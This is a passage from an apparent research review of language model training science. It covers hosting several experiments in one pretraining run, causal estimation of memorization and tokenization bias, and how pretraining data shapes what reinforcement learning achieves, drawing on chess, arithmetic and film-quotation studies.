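In the knowledge experiment, a program checked every 1,000 steps how much probability the model gave to the correct answers to questions about four invented texts. The target for this probability rose steadily from 0 to 0.08. The program doubled the number of paraphrases in the next stretch of training if the probability was more than 5% below the target, and halved it if the probability was more than 5% above. Later in the run, limits on each change prevented large swings. The final probability was 0.05, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly.

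This took about 6.5 million tokens per text, or 0.003% of the training data. That is a rough estimate of what the model needed, and fewer tokens might have been enough. The program kept varying the dose, and the paraphrases, which a small model (GPT-4.1 nano) wrote, may have been less informative than natural text.

The mathematics problems made up 0.09% of the data and needed at most ten steps to solve. The test problems were new, and some were longer than any in training. Guessing on every problem would score 4.3%.

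| Steps needed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the problems in training | 99.6% | 72.9% | 51.5% | 9.1% | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| Control | 39.2% | 8.3% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 2.6% |

The gains at 11 and 12 steps are statistically significant but tiny. Model size mattered more. The 546-million-parameter model whose training data included the problems outscored the 1.5-billion-parameter control, while the 179-million-parameter model did badly even on the simplest problems.

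In the benchmark contamination experiment, putting 4 copies of a question and its answer in the training data raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. Other questions appeared only between roughly 30 and 60 billion tokens into the run. Most of their effect had faded by the end, but some remained for the questions with 144 copies. Some also remained for those with 4 copies, but not for those with 12 or 36. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that these groups of questions differed to begin with.

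### When are experiments independent?

Every inserted text changes the same weights. If poisoned examples also make a model worse at arithmetic, the shared run will understate what the mathematics problems taught it. Bordt and Pawelczyk give a precise condition for ruling this out. Let $Y_i^S$ be the measured outcome of experiment $i$ in a model trained with the set of experiments $S$. The experiments are independent if, for every experiment $i$ and every set $T$ of the others,

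$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\} \cup T}$$

Training involves chance, so the symbol $\overset{d}{=}$ means the two sides have the same probability distribution. The effect a researcher wants to measure is $Y_i^{\{i\}} - Y_i^{\emptyset}$, the outcome with only experiment $i$ minus the outcome with no experiments. Under independence, the shared run gives the same answer, because adding the other nine experiments doesn't change the distribution of experiment $i$'s outcome.

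Checking this condition directly would defeat the purpose of sharing a training run, because ten experiments can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, and each combination would need its own full run.

### Testing for interactions before the main run

Bordt and Pawelczyk's cheaper check, continual pretraining dependence testing, needs only a checkpoint from a comparable model. They used OLMo-2-1B after 210 billion tokens.

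1. Choose one number to represent the outcome of each experiment, such as accuracy on one-step mathematics problems.
2. Resume training from the checkpoint for 100 steps, with text from one experiment replacing about 1% of the data.
3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments and subtract their values without any intervention. This gives one row of a table.
4. Return to the checkpoint and repeat for each of the other experiments.
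5. Do one more run with the text from all of them together.
6. Compare the changes with ordinary fluctuation, measured by training for 2,000 steps with no intervention.

The diagonal of the table holds each experiment's effect on its own outcome, and the other cells hold its effects on the rest.

To see whether the method could detect a known interaction, they first tried it on ten benchmarks with overlapping subject matter. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. The experiments themselves had only small, non-significant effects on one another's results. Training on the mathematics problems, for instance, raised accuracy on one-step problems by 45.4 points, while the other experiments barely changed it. The pattern held with a much later checkpoint and in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

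This test does not match the definition of independence, though. An off-diagonal cell measures experiment $j$'s effect on outcome $i$ when experiment $i$ is absent, whereas independence concerns what happens when both are present. Suppose mathematics problems alone raise a score by 20 points, poisoned text alone leaves it unchanged, and the two together raise it by only 12. The cell for poisoning and mathematics would be zero, even though poisoning cuts the gain from the mathematics problems by 8 points.

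Only the run that combined all the experiments could detect this, and the effects there were smaller than on the diagonal. Bordt and Pawelczyk explain that learning everything at once is harder in so short a run. That is plausible, since the experiments took up about 10% of the data in the combined test, compared with 1.8% in the main run. But it is also a form of the interaction that their definition excludes, and the test doesn't show how much of it remains when the experiments take up only 1.8% of the data.

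The method also doesn't work for experiments that withhold text. The checkpoint had already been trained on the passages that the verbatim memorization experiment was meant to remove, so leaving them out for 100 steps would change nothing. Training for 100 steps also can't reveal an interaction that builds up over 100,000 steps, such as the competition for capacity that Huang and colleagues found between common and rare tasks in small networks.

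### Difference-in-differences: what did one batch change?

We can answer some causal questions without inserting text, because an ordinary training run already contains a usable comparison. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) measured memorization in the Pythia models this way in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, using the models' checkpoints and known data order.

The difficulty is that a model's predictions improve on all text as it trains, including text it hasn't read. A difference-in-differences design, borrowed from economics, subtracts that general improvement. Let $\bar{Y}_c(g)$ be the model's average log-probability at checkpoint $c$ for text it reads at step $g$, and let $\bar{Y}_c(\infty)$ be the same for held-out text. The estimated memorization is

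$$\big[\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\big] - \big[\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\big]$$

With invented figures:

| | Before the batch | After the batch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the batch | −2.50 | −2.30 | +0.20 |
| Held-out text | −2.45 | −2.35 | +0.10 |

The estimate is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. Comparing only the "after" column would give 0.05, because the batch happened to contain slightly harder text.

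This design assumes that the two groups would have improved in parallel if the model had not trained on that batch, and that a batch has no effect before the model trains on it. The groups don't have to be equally difficult, which is useful when a developer has removed duplicates from the training set but not from the held-out set.

Lesci and colleagues followed 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones through the checkpoints. Larger models memorized more and kept it longer, while the 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting memorization. At the end of the first pass through the data, memorization was strongest for the most recent batches and undetectable for many earlier ones. This agrees with Hubble's timing runs but not with Biderman and colleagues, who found no effect of a sequence's position in Pythia's training data. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the results conflict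 because the studies used different measures, since log-probability can reveal a small effect of a text that the model can no longer reproduce.

Zhang and colleagues needed 400 models to estimate memorization for individual documents. Here one finished run is enough, but the result is an average over text used at about the same time in training.

### Regression discontinuity: the edge of the vocabulary

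Other treatments are far from random but have a sharp cutoff. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, typically builds its vocabulary one entry at a time, for example by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose in advance, such as 32,000 entries. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model reads it as one token, and otherwise as "he" and "llo". A perfect model would give the word the same probability either way.

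In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) measured how far real models depart from this. They used a regression discontinuity design, which fits a trend on each side of the vocabulary cutoff and measures the jump between them. Entries close to the cutoff, such as those ranked 31,999 and 32,001, are much alike. Comparing all the words inside the vocabulary with all those outside would mislead, since the ones inside are more common.

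Suppose log-probability falls by 0.2 for every 1,000 ranks and by another 3 at the cutoff. An entry 2,500 ranks above the cutoff and one 2,500 ranks below it then differ by 4, of which 1 comes from the trend over the 5,000 ranks between them. The remaining 3 is the gap between the fitted lines at the cutoff, which is the effect of an entry having its own token.

In a model with 57 million parameters, the fitted log-probabilities were −7.72 for strings with their own token and −10.60 for strings without one. The difference of 2.88 means that having its own token makes a string about 18 times as probable ($e^{2.88}$). At 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The difference fell early in training and then grew, which is odd because a perfect model would have no difference.

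The estimate strictly applies only near the cutoff, but it may hold more widely because the trends on either side were almost flat. The method also requires the list of entries that would have come next. Developers of open models, including Pythia and OLMo, usually don't publish this list, so Lesci and colleagues had to train their own tokenizers and models.

### How serious is interference?

Both designs deal with differences between the treated and untreated groups, but they assume that treating one unit doesn't affect the others' outcomes, which statisticians call no interference. This assumption fails in a vaccine trial, for example, if vaccinated people stop infecting the control group. König and colleagues consider the assumption questionable in every single-run design because all the units share one set of weights, and they note that it has received little discussion. If a training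 batch contains text much like the held-out text, training on it also improves the model on the held-out text, so difference-in-differences understates memorization.

Privacy audits show that experiments sharing a training run can interfere with each other. In a one-run audit, researchers prepare many marked texts, called canaries, add a random selection to the training data, and then try to work out from the model which ones were added. According to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025), interference between canaries is one of three reasons such audits fall short. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports better audits with canaries chosen to interfere less, though these audits were still weaker than those that use many runs.

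Canaries in one audit compete on the same test, whereas most of Bordt and Pawelczyk's ten experiments were largely unrelated. Their model's overall performance also barely changed. Its loss on held-out text was 2.6100, against 2.6088 for the control, and its accuracy on benchmark questions outside the experiments was 55.15%, against 55.51%. This is good evidence that the experiments did no general damage, which might have discouraged developers from hosting them. It is weaker evidence about interactions, because an average over ordinary text could easily hide a change in how well the model remembers one kind of canary.

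The five replications are more relevant, but they matched earlier findings only in direction, not in size. For instance, the model reproduced 74% of the passages that its training data did not contain verbatim, compared with about 40% in the original study. The two studies used different models and data, so nobody can tell whether the other nine experiments contributed to the gap.

Training the same model with only one of the experiments and comparing the results would be a more direct check, as Wei and colleagues did for Hubble's three categories of text. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this would take another 15 days on the same machine. Until someone does it, shared runs are safest for the experiments Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend, which make a small change to the data and measure an outcome that responds strongly to it. Shared runs are poorly suited to removing a whole topic, since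 the filter in *Alignment Pretraining* flagged about five times as large a share of the data as all ten of these experiments altered together.

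## Can the path from pretraining to reinforcement learning be studied in small models?

Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but its effects are hard to interpret in a released model. If the model's mathematics score doubles, it may have learned new methods, or it may have become more likely to use solutions like the thousands it read in pretraining. Outsiders rarely know what the model learned in pretraining. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez et al., 2025) points out that many studies start from Qwen models, whose developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in the pretraining data. Some released models improve greatly under reinforcement learning while others stagnate, and differences in pretraining are a likely cause.

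Researchers can know a model's full training history if they train every stage from scratch on known data. Altering an existing model's starting probabilities takes less compute but leaves most of that history unknown. Training from scratch is practical only with small models, so the question is whether any findings from them hold for large ones.

### The chess pipeline

Shen and colleagues chose chess because a program can check every move exactly and even small networks learn to play passably. In their four-token notation, a rook move from c8 to c1 that gives check looks like this:

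```
R   c8   c1   +
```

For pretraining they collected 54 billion tokens of fast chess games that people played on Lichess in 2022. They deleted every game that passed through the starting position of a puzzle they planned to use later, so the model did not see those positions in pretraining. Outsiders could not guarantee this for a released model.

A pretrained model with 200 million parameters generated the candidate lines of play for supervised fine-tuning. For each puzzle, it proposed eight first moves and played out several continuations of each. A program merged the lines that began with the same moves into a tree and wrote the tree out branch by branch. A verifier, such as the chess engine Stockfish, picked the best line as the answer. The "reasoning" therefore consists entirely of chess moves.

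In one puzzle of the kind used for reinforcement learning, Black has to find four moves in a row: the rook check above, a queen sacrifice, a recapture and checkmate. The environment plays White's replies, and three correct moves out of four earn nothing. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each puzzle eight times and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

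$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards all equal the average, so every $A_i$ is zero and the puzzle provides no training signal. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a starting model that succeeds at least occasionally.

### Predicting the returns to reinforcement learning

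The team ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning on models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Within the range they measured, the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt rose by a fixed amount each time the compute for reinforcement learning grew tenfold:

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations spent on reinforcement learning, $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at a reference amount $C_{\text{ref}}$ (the team used $10^{20}$), and $B$ is the gain in score per tenfold increase in $C$. If a model scored 0.30 at the reference amount and $B$ were 0.05, a tenth of that compute would give a score of 0.25. The straight line approximates the middle of an S-shaped curve, so it can't continue indefinitely.

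Models with a lower loss on unseen human games after pretraining scored higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score rose from 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value as the compute for reinforcement learning grew. The slope $B$, which measures how fast a model improved, depended more on the amount of pretraining data than on model size. In fits that each left out one model size, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised $B$ by 0.016 to 0.019, while ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.004 to 0.014.

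The fit predicted the scores of a left-out run with a typical error of about 0.02. When Shen and colleagues left out every run at 680 million parameters and predicted those scores from the smaller models, the error rose to 0.048. They advise readers to expect at least that much error at larger sizes.

These runs also show how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The 20-million-parameter model got its best first-attempt scores with about 5% of compute spent on reinforcement learning at small budgets and 32% at large ones. A weak model rarely solves a puzzle, so it gains most from more pretraining, but those gains shrink as pretraining continues. The fitted law shows a similar rise, from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is best to 28% where a 680-million-parameter model is best. Many other splits score almost as well, so the upward trend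 is more reliable than any particular percentage.

### What several attempts reveal

The picture changes if the model gets more than one attempt. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. Consider a test with two problems and invented success rates:

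| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 64% | 98% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Training made this model far more reliable on problem A and cost it problem B. Pass@1 shows only the improvement.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in released models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems at $k=1$, but their starting models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k=128$. To check whether lucky guesses explained the result,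 the team read solutions to the hardest questions that the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 questions. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions more frequent and adds no new ones.

Some experiments on artificial tasks suggest the opposite. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models two functions, *f* and *g*, but withheld the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). The models could then learn the combination through reinforcement learning. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations and found that trained models reused these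 parts in larger problems and in trees of unfamiliar shapes, which a pass@k score alone would not have shown.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit on such learning. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five sub-problems when the fine-tuning data included chains of two. It brought no improvement when the data included only single sub-problems, even though the model could solve each one. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result but does not resolve it.

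### Easy puzzles and hard puzzles

In chess, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 at every model size tested. Pass@16 rose for the 20-million-parameter model but stayed nearly flat for the larger ones, and sometimes fell slightly. These results agree with those of Yue and colleagues. Because a chess position has a limited number of legal moves, Shen and colleagues could also examine the underlying probabilities. They sampled 128 reasoning traces per puzzle and averaged the probability the model gave each move, before and after reinforcement learning.

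The simplest kind of strengthening would raise every probability to the same power and rescale the results to add up to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(\text{move}) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(\text{move})^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. The most likely move becomes more likely, but the order of the moves never changes. In a 50-million-parameter model after 750 training steps, the best single value of $\alpha$ was 1.35, and it accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

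The team then sorted the changes on individual puzzles. Three patterns stood out:

- The correct move was already among the model's top three and became more probable.
- The correct move rose from a probability below 5% into the top three.
- The correct move stayed outside the top three, while the model's favourite wrong move became more probable.

Most changes on easy puzzles followed the first pattern. The other two patterns were more common on harder puzzles. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and reinforcement learning then made the right move the most likely, although a different wrong move kept a substantial share. Improvements like this are partly offset by the cases where mistakes became entrenched, which helps explain why pass@16 barely changes.

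These results rule out uniform strengthening. They are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning finds anything the model could not already do, because repeated sampling might also have found a move that counts as a rescue here. For example, a move with a probability of 4% will turn up at least once in 16 attempts about 48% of the time. Both sides of the dispute can cite such a case, since one side asks whether the model could produce the answer at all and the other asks whether it would normally do so.

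In their reasoning traces, the models also considered more and better candidate moves, but they did not look further ahead and rarely found continuations of more than five moves.

### Does the starting model already know the solutions?

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, attribute the conflicting results to how difficult the problems were relative to pretraining. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then applied reinforcement learning with problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

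On problems no longer than those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Problems of 11 to 14 operations were just beyond the pretraining range, and the base model solved them occasionally. Reinforcement learning on these raised pass@128 by up to 42%, and the gains extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems that were far too hard did not bring the same gains. One simple explanation is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail.

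The same study measured how much a model needs to see of a new setting in pretraining before reinforcement learning can transfer a skill to it. It moved the arithmetic into a new setting, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When simple problems in the new setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two.

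The best way to split a fixed compute budget between midtraining and reinforcement learning also depended on problem difficulty. Giving 20% to reinforcement learning produced the best first-attempt scores on problems of 11 to 14 operations, while giving it 80% worked better on longer problems.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, including much mathematics, and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. Some random seeds did not improve at all at these early checkpoints, and the reported scores exclude those runs. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When it followed supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions,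 pass@1 still rose, but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues infer that the loss of variety comes from supervised fine-tuning rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

That can't be the whole explanation. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and these still fell behind at large *k*. An advantage at $k=32$ may also disappear by $k=256$. More of the evidence fits a broader explanation, in which reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's answers when the model has already learned worked solutions to similar problems, at any earlier stage of training. The pretraining data of released base models may well have included such solutions, but checking this requires a known corpus.

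This study's results agree with the chess results on one point. A model with 4 billion parameters started with a higher score than the smaller one, but its gain from reinforcement learning was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain.

### One format crowds out the others

Zhao and colleagues pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on a known corpus of mathematical documents and up to three sets of worked solutions, each with a recognizable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as code in two different styles, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are written in ordinary language. The format of an answer therefore showed which part of the pretraining data the model was drawing on.

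The team then applied reinforcement learning directly, without a separate fine-tuning stage, using questions from GSM8K. In less than one pass through the questions, a 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets switched to giving nearly every answer in the TinyGSM format. Accuracy rose most during this switch. Pass@64 fell slightly by the end, as one would expect if worked solutions in pretraining have the same effect as fine-tuning. This narrowing depends partly on the penalty for departing from the base model. A stronger penalty preserved some answers in ordinary language and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same pass@1.

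It is harder to predict which format will become dominant. In another small model, 62% of the answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format before reinforcement learning and 28% were in the TinyGSM format, yet TinyGSM became dominant. Doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining left the starting proportions similar, but OpenMathInstruct1 became dominant and accuracy dropped. The dominant format was not always the most common one at the start or the most accurate one.

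The format that took over also depended on model size. A model with a billion parameters, pretrained on the same three datasets as the first small model, settled on ordinary language, even though at the start this was its rarest format and its TinyGSM answers were more accurate. It still finished with a higher score than the small model. A researcher using the 150-million-parameter model as a stand-in would have correctly predicted that one format would take over, but would have been wrong about which.

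Training on GSM8K also improved scores on MATH-500, a harder collection of problems. The larger model pretrained on all three sets rose from 33.4% to 43.8%, though its pretraining data had included synthetic problems resembling those in MATH-500. A model whose pretraining data included worked solutions only from TinyGSM rose from 4.8% to 9.6%.

### Small agents that beat their teachers

Agents take many steps and see the result of each, whereas puzzles and word problems are short exercises. In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) trained agents of 5 to 50 million parameters from random weights in three simulated environments. The agents first learned to imitate a much larger language model's successful attempts. They then practised in the environment with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning method that Zhao and colleagues mainly used.

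| Environment | What the agent does | Large expert | Best small agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | Survives and makes tools in a game with 22 achievements | 12 achievements | 15.4 achievements |
| WebShop | Searches for and buys a product that fits a request | 70% | 67.2% |
| Alfworld-Dialogue | Asks about vague household instructions, then carries them out | 67.9% | 74.4% |

The Alfworld-Dialogue result is an average over three seeds on unseen tasks, while the other two results measure performance during training. In the first and third environments, the small agents outperformed their teacher models, so practice improved them beyond what imitation had achieved. Sorokin and colleagues report success rates but not pass@k, so it is unclear whether the agents could already have succeeded before practice, given enough attempts.

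A version with 12.6 million parameters that plays Crafter from images went from 9.0 achievements after imitation to 18.5 after 50 million decisions. GPT-6 Astra's published score is 16.9, although that model received text and the evaluation protocols differ. Training on a single environment can evidently make up for a much smaller model size.

Reinforcement learning also damaged the agents' language. Rewards depended only on the agents' actions, and after long training with PPO alone, 72% of responses in a Crafter test repeated the marker that introduces an action. The figure was 3% for an agent that had continued to receive lessons from the expert, though it had trained for only about half as many steps. The lessons raised success in WebShop from 50.0% to 67.2% but lowered it in Alfworld-Dialogue.

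These agents are useful for studying how a model learns from long sequences of actions, but poorly suited to studying how broad pretraining affects that learning, because they have had none. Sorokin and colleagues use "pretraining" to mean imitating one expert at one task, whereas a frontier agent is pretrained on trillions of tokens of text about many subjects.

### How closely does chess resemble language?

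The chess models learn from a large amount of human play before reinforcement learning, but chess play is much simpler than writing. The vocabulary is tiny, and a model needs neither fluency nor knowledge of the world to choose a move. Each puzzle has one designated solution that a program can check, while many real requests have several good answers, or answers that a program can't score.

Chess pretraining also responds to data differently from language pretraining. In the fitted loss curves for chess, training on ten times as many tokens removes about 79% of the data-dependent part of the loss, compared with about 48% in an earlier estimate for language. A developer of language models therefore has no reason to adopt the 32% figure for reinforcement learning, and Shen and colleagues warn against reading their numbers as predictions for language models.

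To see whether the general pattern holds for text, they pretrained a model with the OLMo-2 design and about a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematics from the web. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens and gave each the same fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss again reached higher scores, and the gain per tenfold increase in compute again rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

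This is good evidence that the pattern is not specific to chess, but the experiment tested only part of the law. It used one model size, so it could not test the effect of size or the best way to divide a budget. All the checkpoints came from one main run, in which loss falls as the number of tokens grows, so the two predictors are hard to separate. The experiment also measured only pass@1. It did not test whether reinforcement learning makes rare correct steps more likely in difficult mathematics in this model, as it does with moves in hard puzzles.

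## What is learned by changing a base model before reinforcement learning?

Researchers can start from a model that somebody else pretrained, instead of training every stage from scratch as Shen and colleagues did with chess. They raise or lower the probability of one behaviour, apply the same reinforcement learning to each version and compare the results. Every version shares the rest of the model's history, even if the researchers don't know what it is.

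### A film quotation as the task

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, chose a task that a program can check exactly. The model has to produce the line about a box of chocolates from *Forrest Gump*, word for word. The team made two altered copies of each model. They fine-tuned one copy on film dialogue in which one example in five was the target line, to make the line more likely. They trained the other copy to increase its loss on the line until it almost never produced it.

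Reinforcement learning then maximized

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{c}\,r(x,y) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. It keeps training from making the model's language less fluent to increase the reward. A smaller $c$ gives the reward more weight.

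The basic reward was 1 for a response containing the line, less a deduction for extra words, and 0 for anything else. Ignoring the deduction, a line with starting probability $p$ has the following probability in the model that best satisfies the objective:

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/c}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/c}}$$

With $c = 0.1$, a model that starts at 3.52% should end at 99.9%, and one that starts at 0.48% should end at 99.1%, so the penalty doesn't prevent learning in either case. Only a model that starts at exactly 0% has to stay at 0%.

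### How rare is too rare?

The two starting rates led to very different results. The table shows how often, in percent, each model produced the line before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Probability raised | Unmodified | Probability lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8 → 99.6 | 3.52 → 99.9 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0 → 98.7 | 0.48 → 10.0 | 0 → 0 |
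| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0 → 92.5 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 0 → 0 |

The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then improved rapidly. Clay and colleagues write that Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, but its rate rose twentyfold from 0.48%, so it may have been slow. Model size can't explain the pattern, because a copy of the same small model with a raised starting rate reached 98.7%.

The likely cause is sampling. A model learns from this reward only when it happens to produce the line. The chance of at least one success in a batch follows the same formula as pass@k:

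| Responses in the batch | Start of 3.52% | Start of 0.48% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 4% |
| 32 | 68% | 14% |
| 128 | 99% | 46% |

Another of the team's experiments sampled eight responses per prompt. In batches of that size, the first model, with a success rate of 3.52%, would succeed at least once in about one batch in four, and the second, at 0.48%, in about one in 26. Over 40 batches, that comes to about 11 successful responses for the first model and 1.5 for the second. Each success makes the next more likely, so the early difference compounds. If a model needs a certain number of successes before it starts to improve quickly, and the first model gets there in 40 steps, the second would need about 290. A longer run or larger batches might have let the second, smaller model improve too.

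Clay and colleagues present these results as a test of the coverage principle from *The Coverage Principle* (2025). According to this principle, pretraining prepares a model for reinforcement learning mainly by making good responses probable enough to turn up in samples. Results from ordinary mathematics training fit this idea. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, which covers hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, reports that high scores after supervised fine-tuning often failed to predict scores after reinforcement learning. The loss on unseen worked solutions predicted scores after reinforcement learning well, as did success within a large number of attempts, which is close to a direct measure of coverage.

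The problem also occurs outside controlled experiments. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run whose reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model could not do the task. Its remedies include using easier tasks and checking before training that some groups of attempts contain both successes and failures.

### Partial credit

A sparse reward pays only for complete success, while a dense reward also pays for progress. For the film line, Clay and colleagues used the edit distance $D$, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the response into the target:

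$$r_{\text{dense}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the length of the longer text. If the target were "box of chocolates", which has 17 characters, "bag of chocolates" would need two substitutions and earn 0.88. Under the sparse reward it would earn nothing.

With this dense reward, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact line 48.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% under the sparse reward. Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0%, up from 0.71%. But the copy of Qwen3-1.7B with the raised probability matched the line less often than under the sparse reward, probably because a near miss receives almost as much reward as the exact text. Models that started at 0% stayed there. A dense reward can only rank responses that the model produces, so it helps little if none of them comes close to the target.

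The parallel test used one problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, but both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution for five milestones, such as a correct factorization, and gave more credit for later ones. The wrong answer 118, which counts (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6.

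The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 128 attempts.

| | Probability raised | Unmodified | Probability lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Sparse reward | 85.9 | 10.2 | 0 |
| Dense reward | 86.7 | 92.2 | 0 |

Partial credit clearly helped the unmodified model. But Clay and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviour with almost no support in the base model, contrary to the view that reinforcement learning only strengthens existing solutions. A model that is right 3.9% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 128 attempts, so it could already find the solution. The runs that started at 0% are a closer test of the claim, and the dense reward failed in those too.

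The copy with the lowered probability did learn something, as its average reward rose to about 0.6. Clay and colleagues take this as a sign that it was relearning the intermediate steps. But 0.6 is also exactly the reward for answering 118, so a model trained to avoid 117 may have learned to give that nearly correct answer instead. The team trained and tested on the same problem, so the result doesn't show whether the model became better at mathematics in general.

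This test also shows that the starting rate does not determine the final rate. Under a sparse reward, one model rose from 3.5% to 99.9% on the film line, while another rose from 3.9% to only 10.2% on the mathematics problem. The film line is a single fixed text, but many different chains of reasoning can lead to a correct answer, so rewarding one may do less to make the others more likely.

Dense rewards do not always help either. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, a task it never solved at the start. They tried methods that value a reasoning step by completing the solution from that point several times and counting successes. No completion succeeded, so every step received a value of zero. When they used a stronger model to complete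 the solutions, about half of the steps received a non-zero value, but the model being trained degenerated into repeating itself.

Mixing in easier puzzles, with five branches of five nodes, solved the problem under an ordinary sparse reward. Puzzles with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to explore two branches and stop. Clay and colleagues' rewards avoided the zero-value problem by comparing each response with a known solution, which a developer won't have for an unsolved problem.

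### Rewards assigned at random

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right, raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from random rewards.

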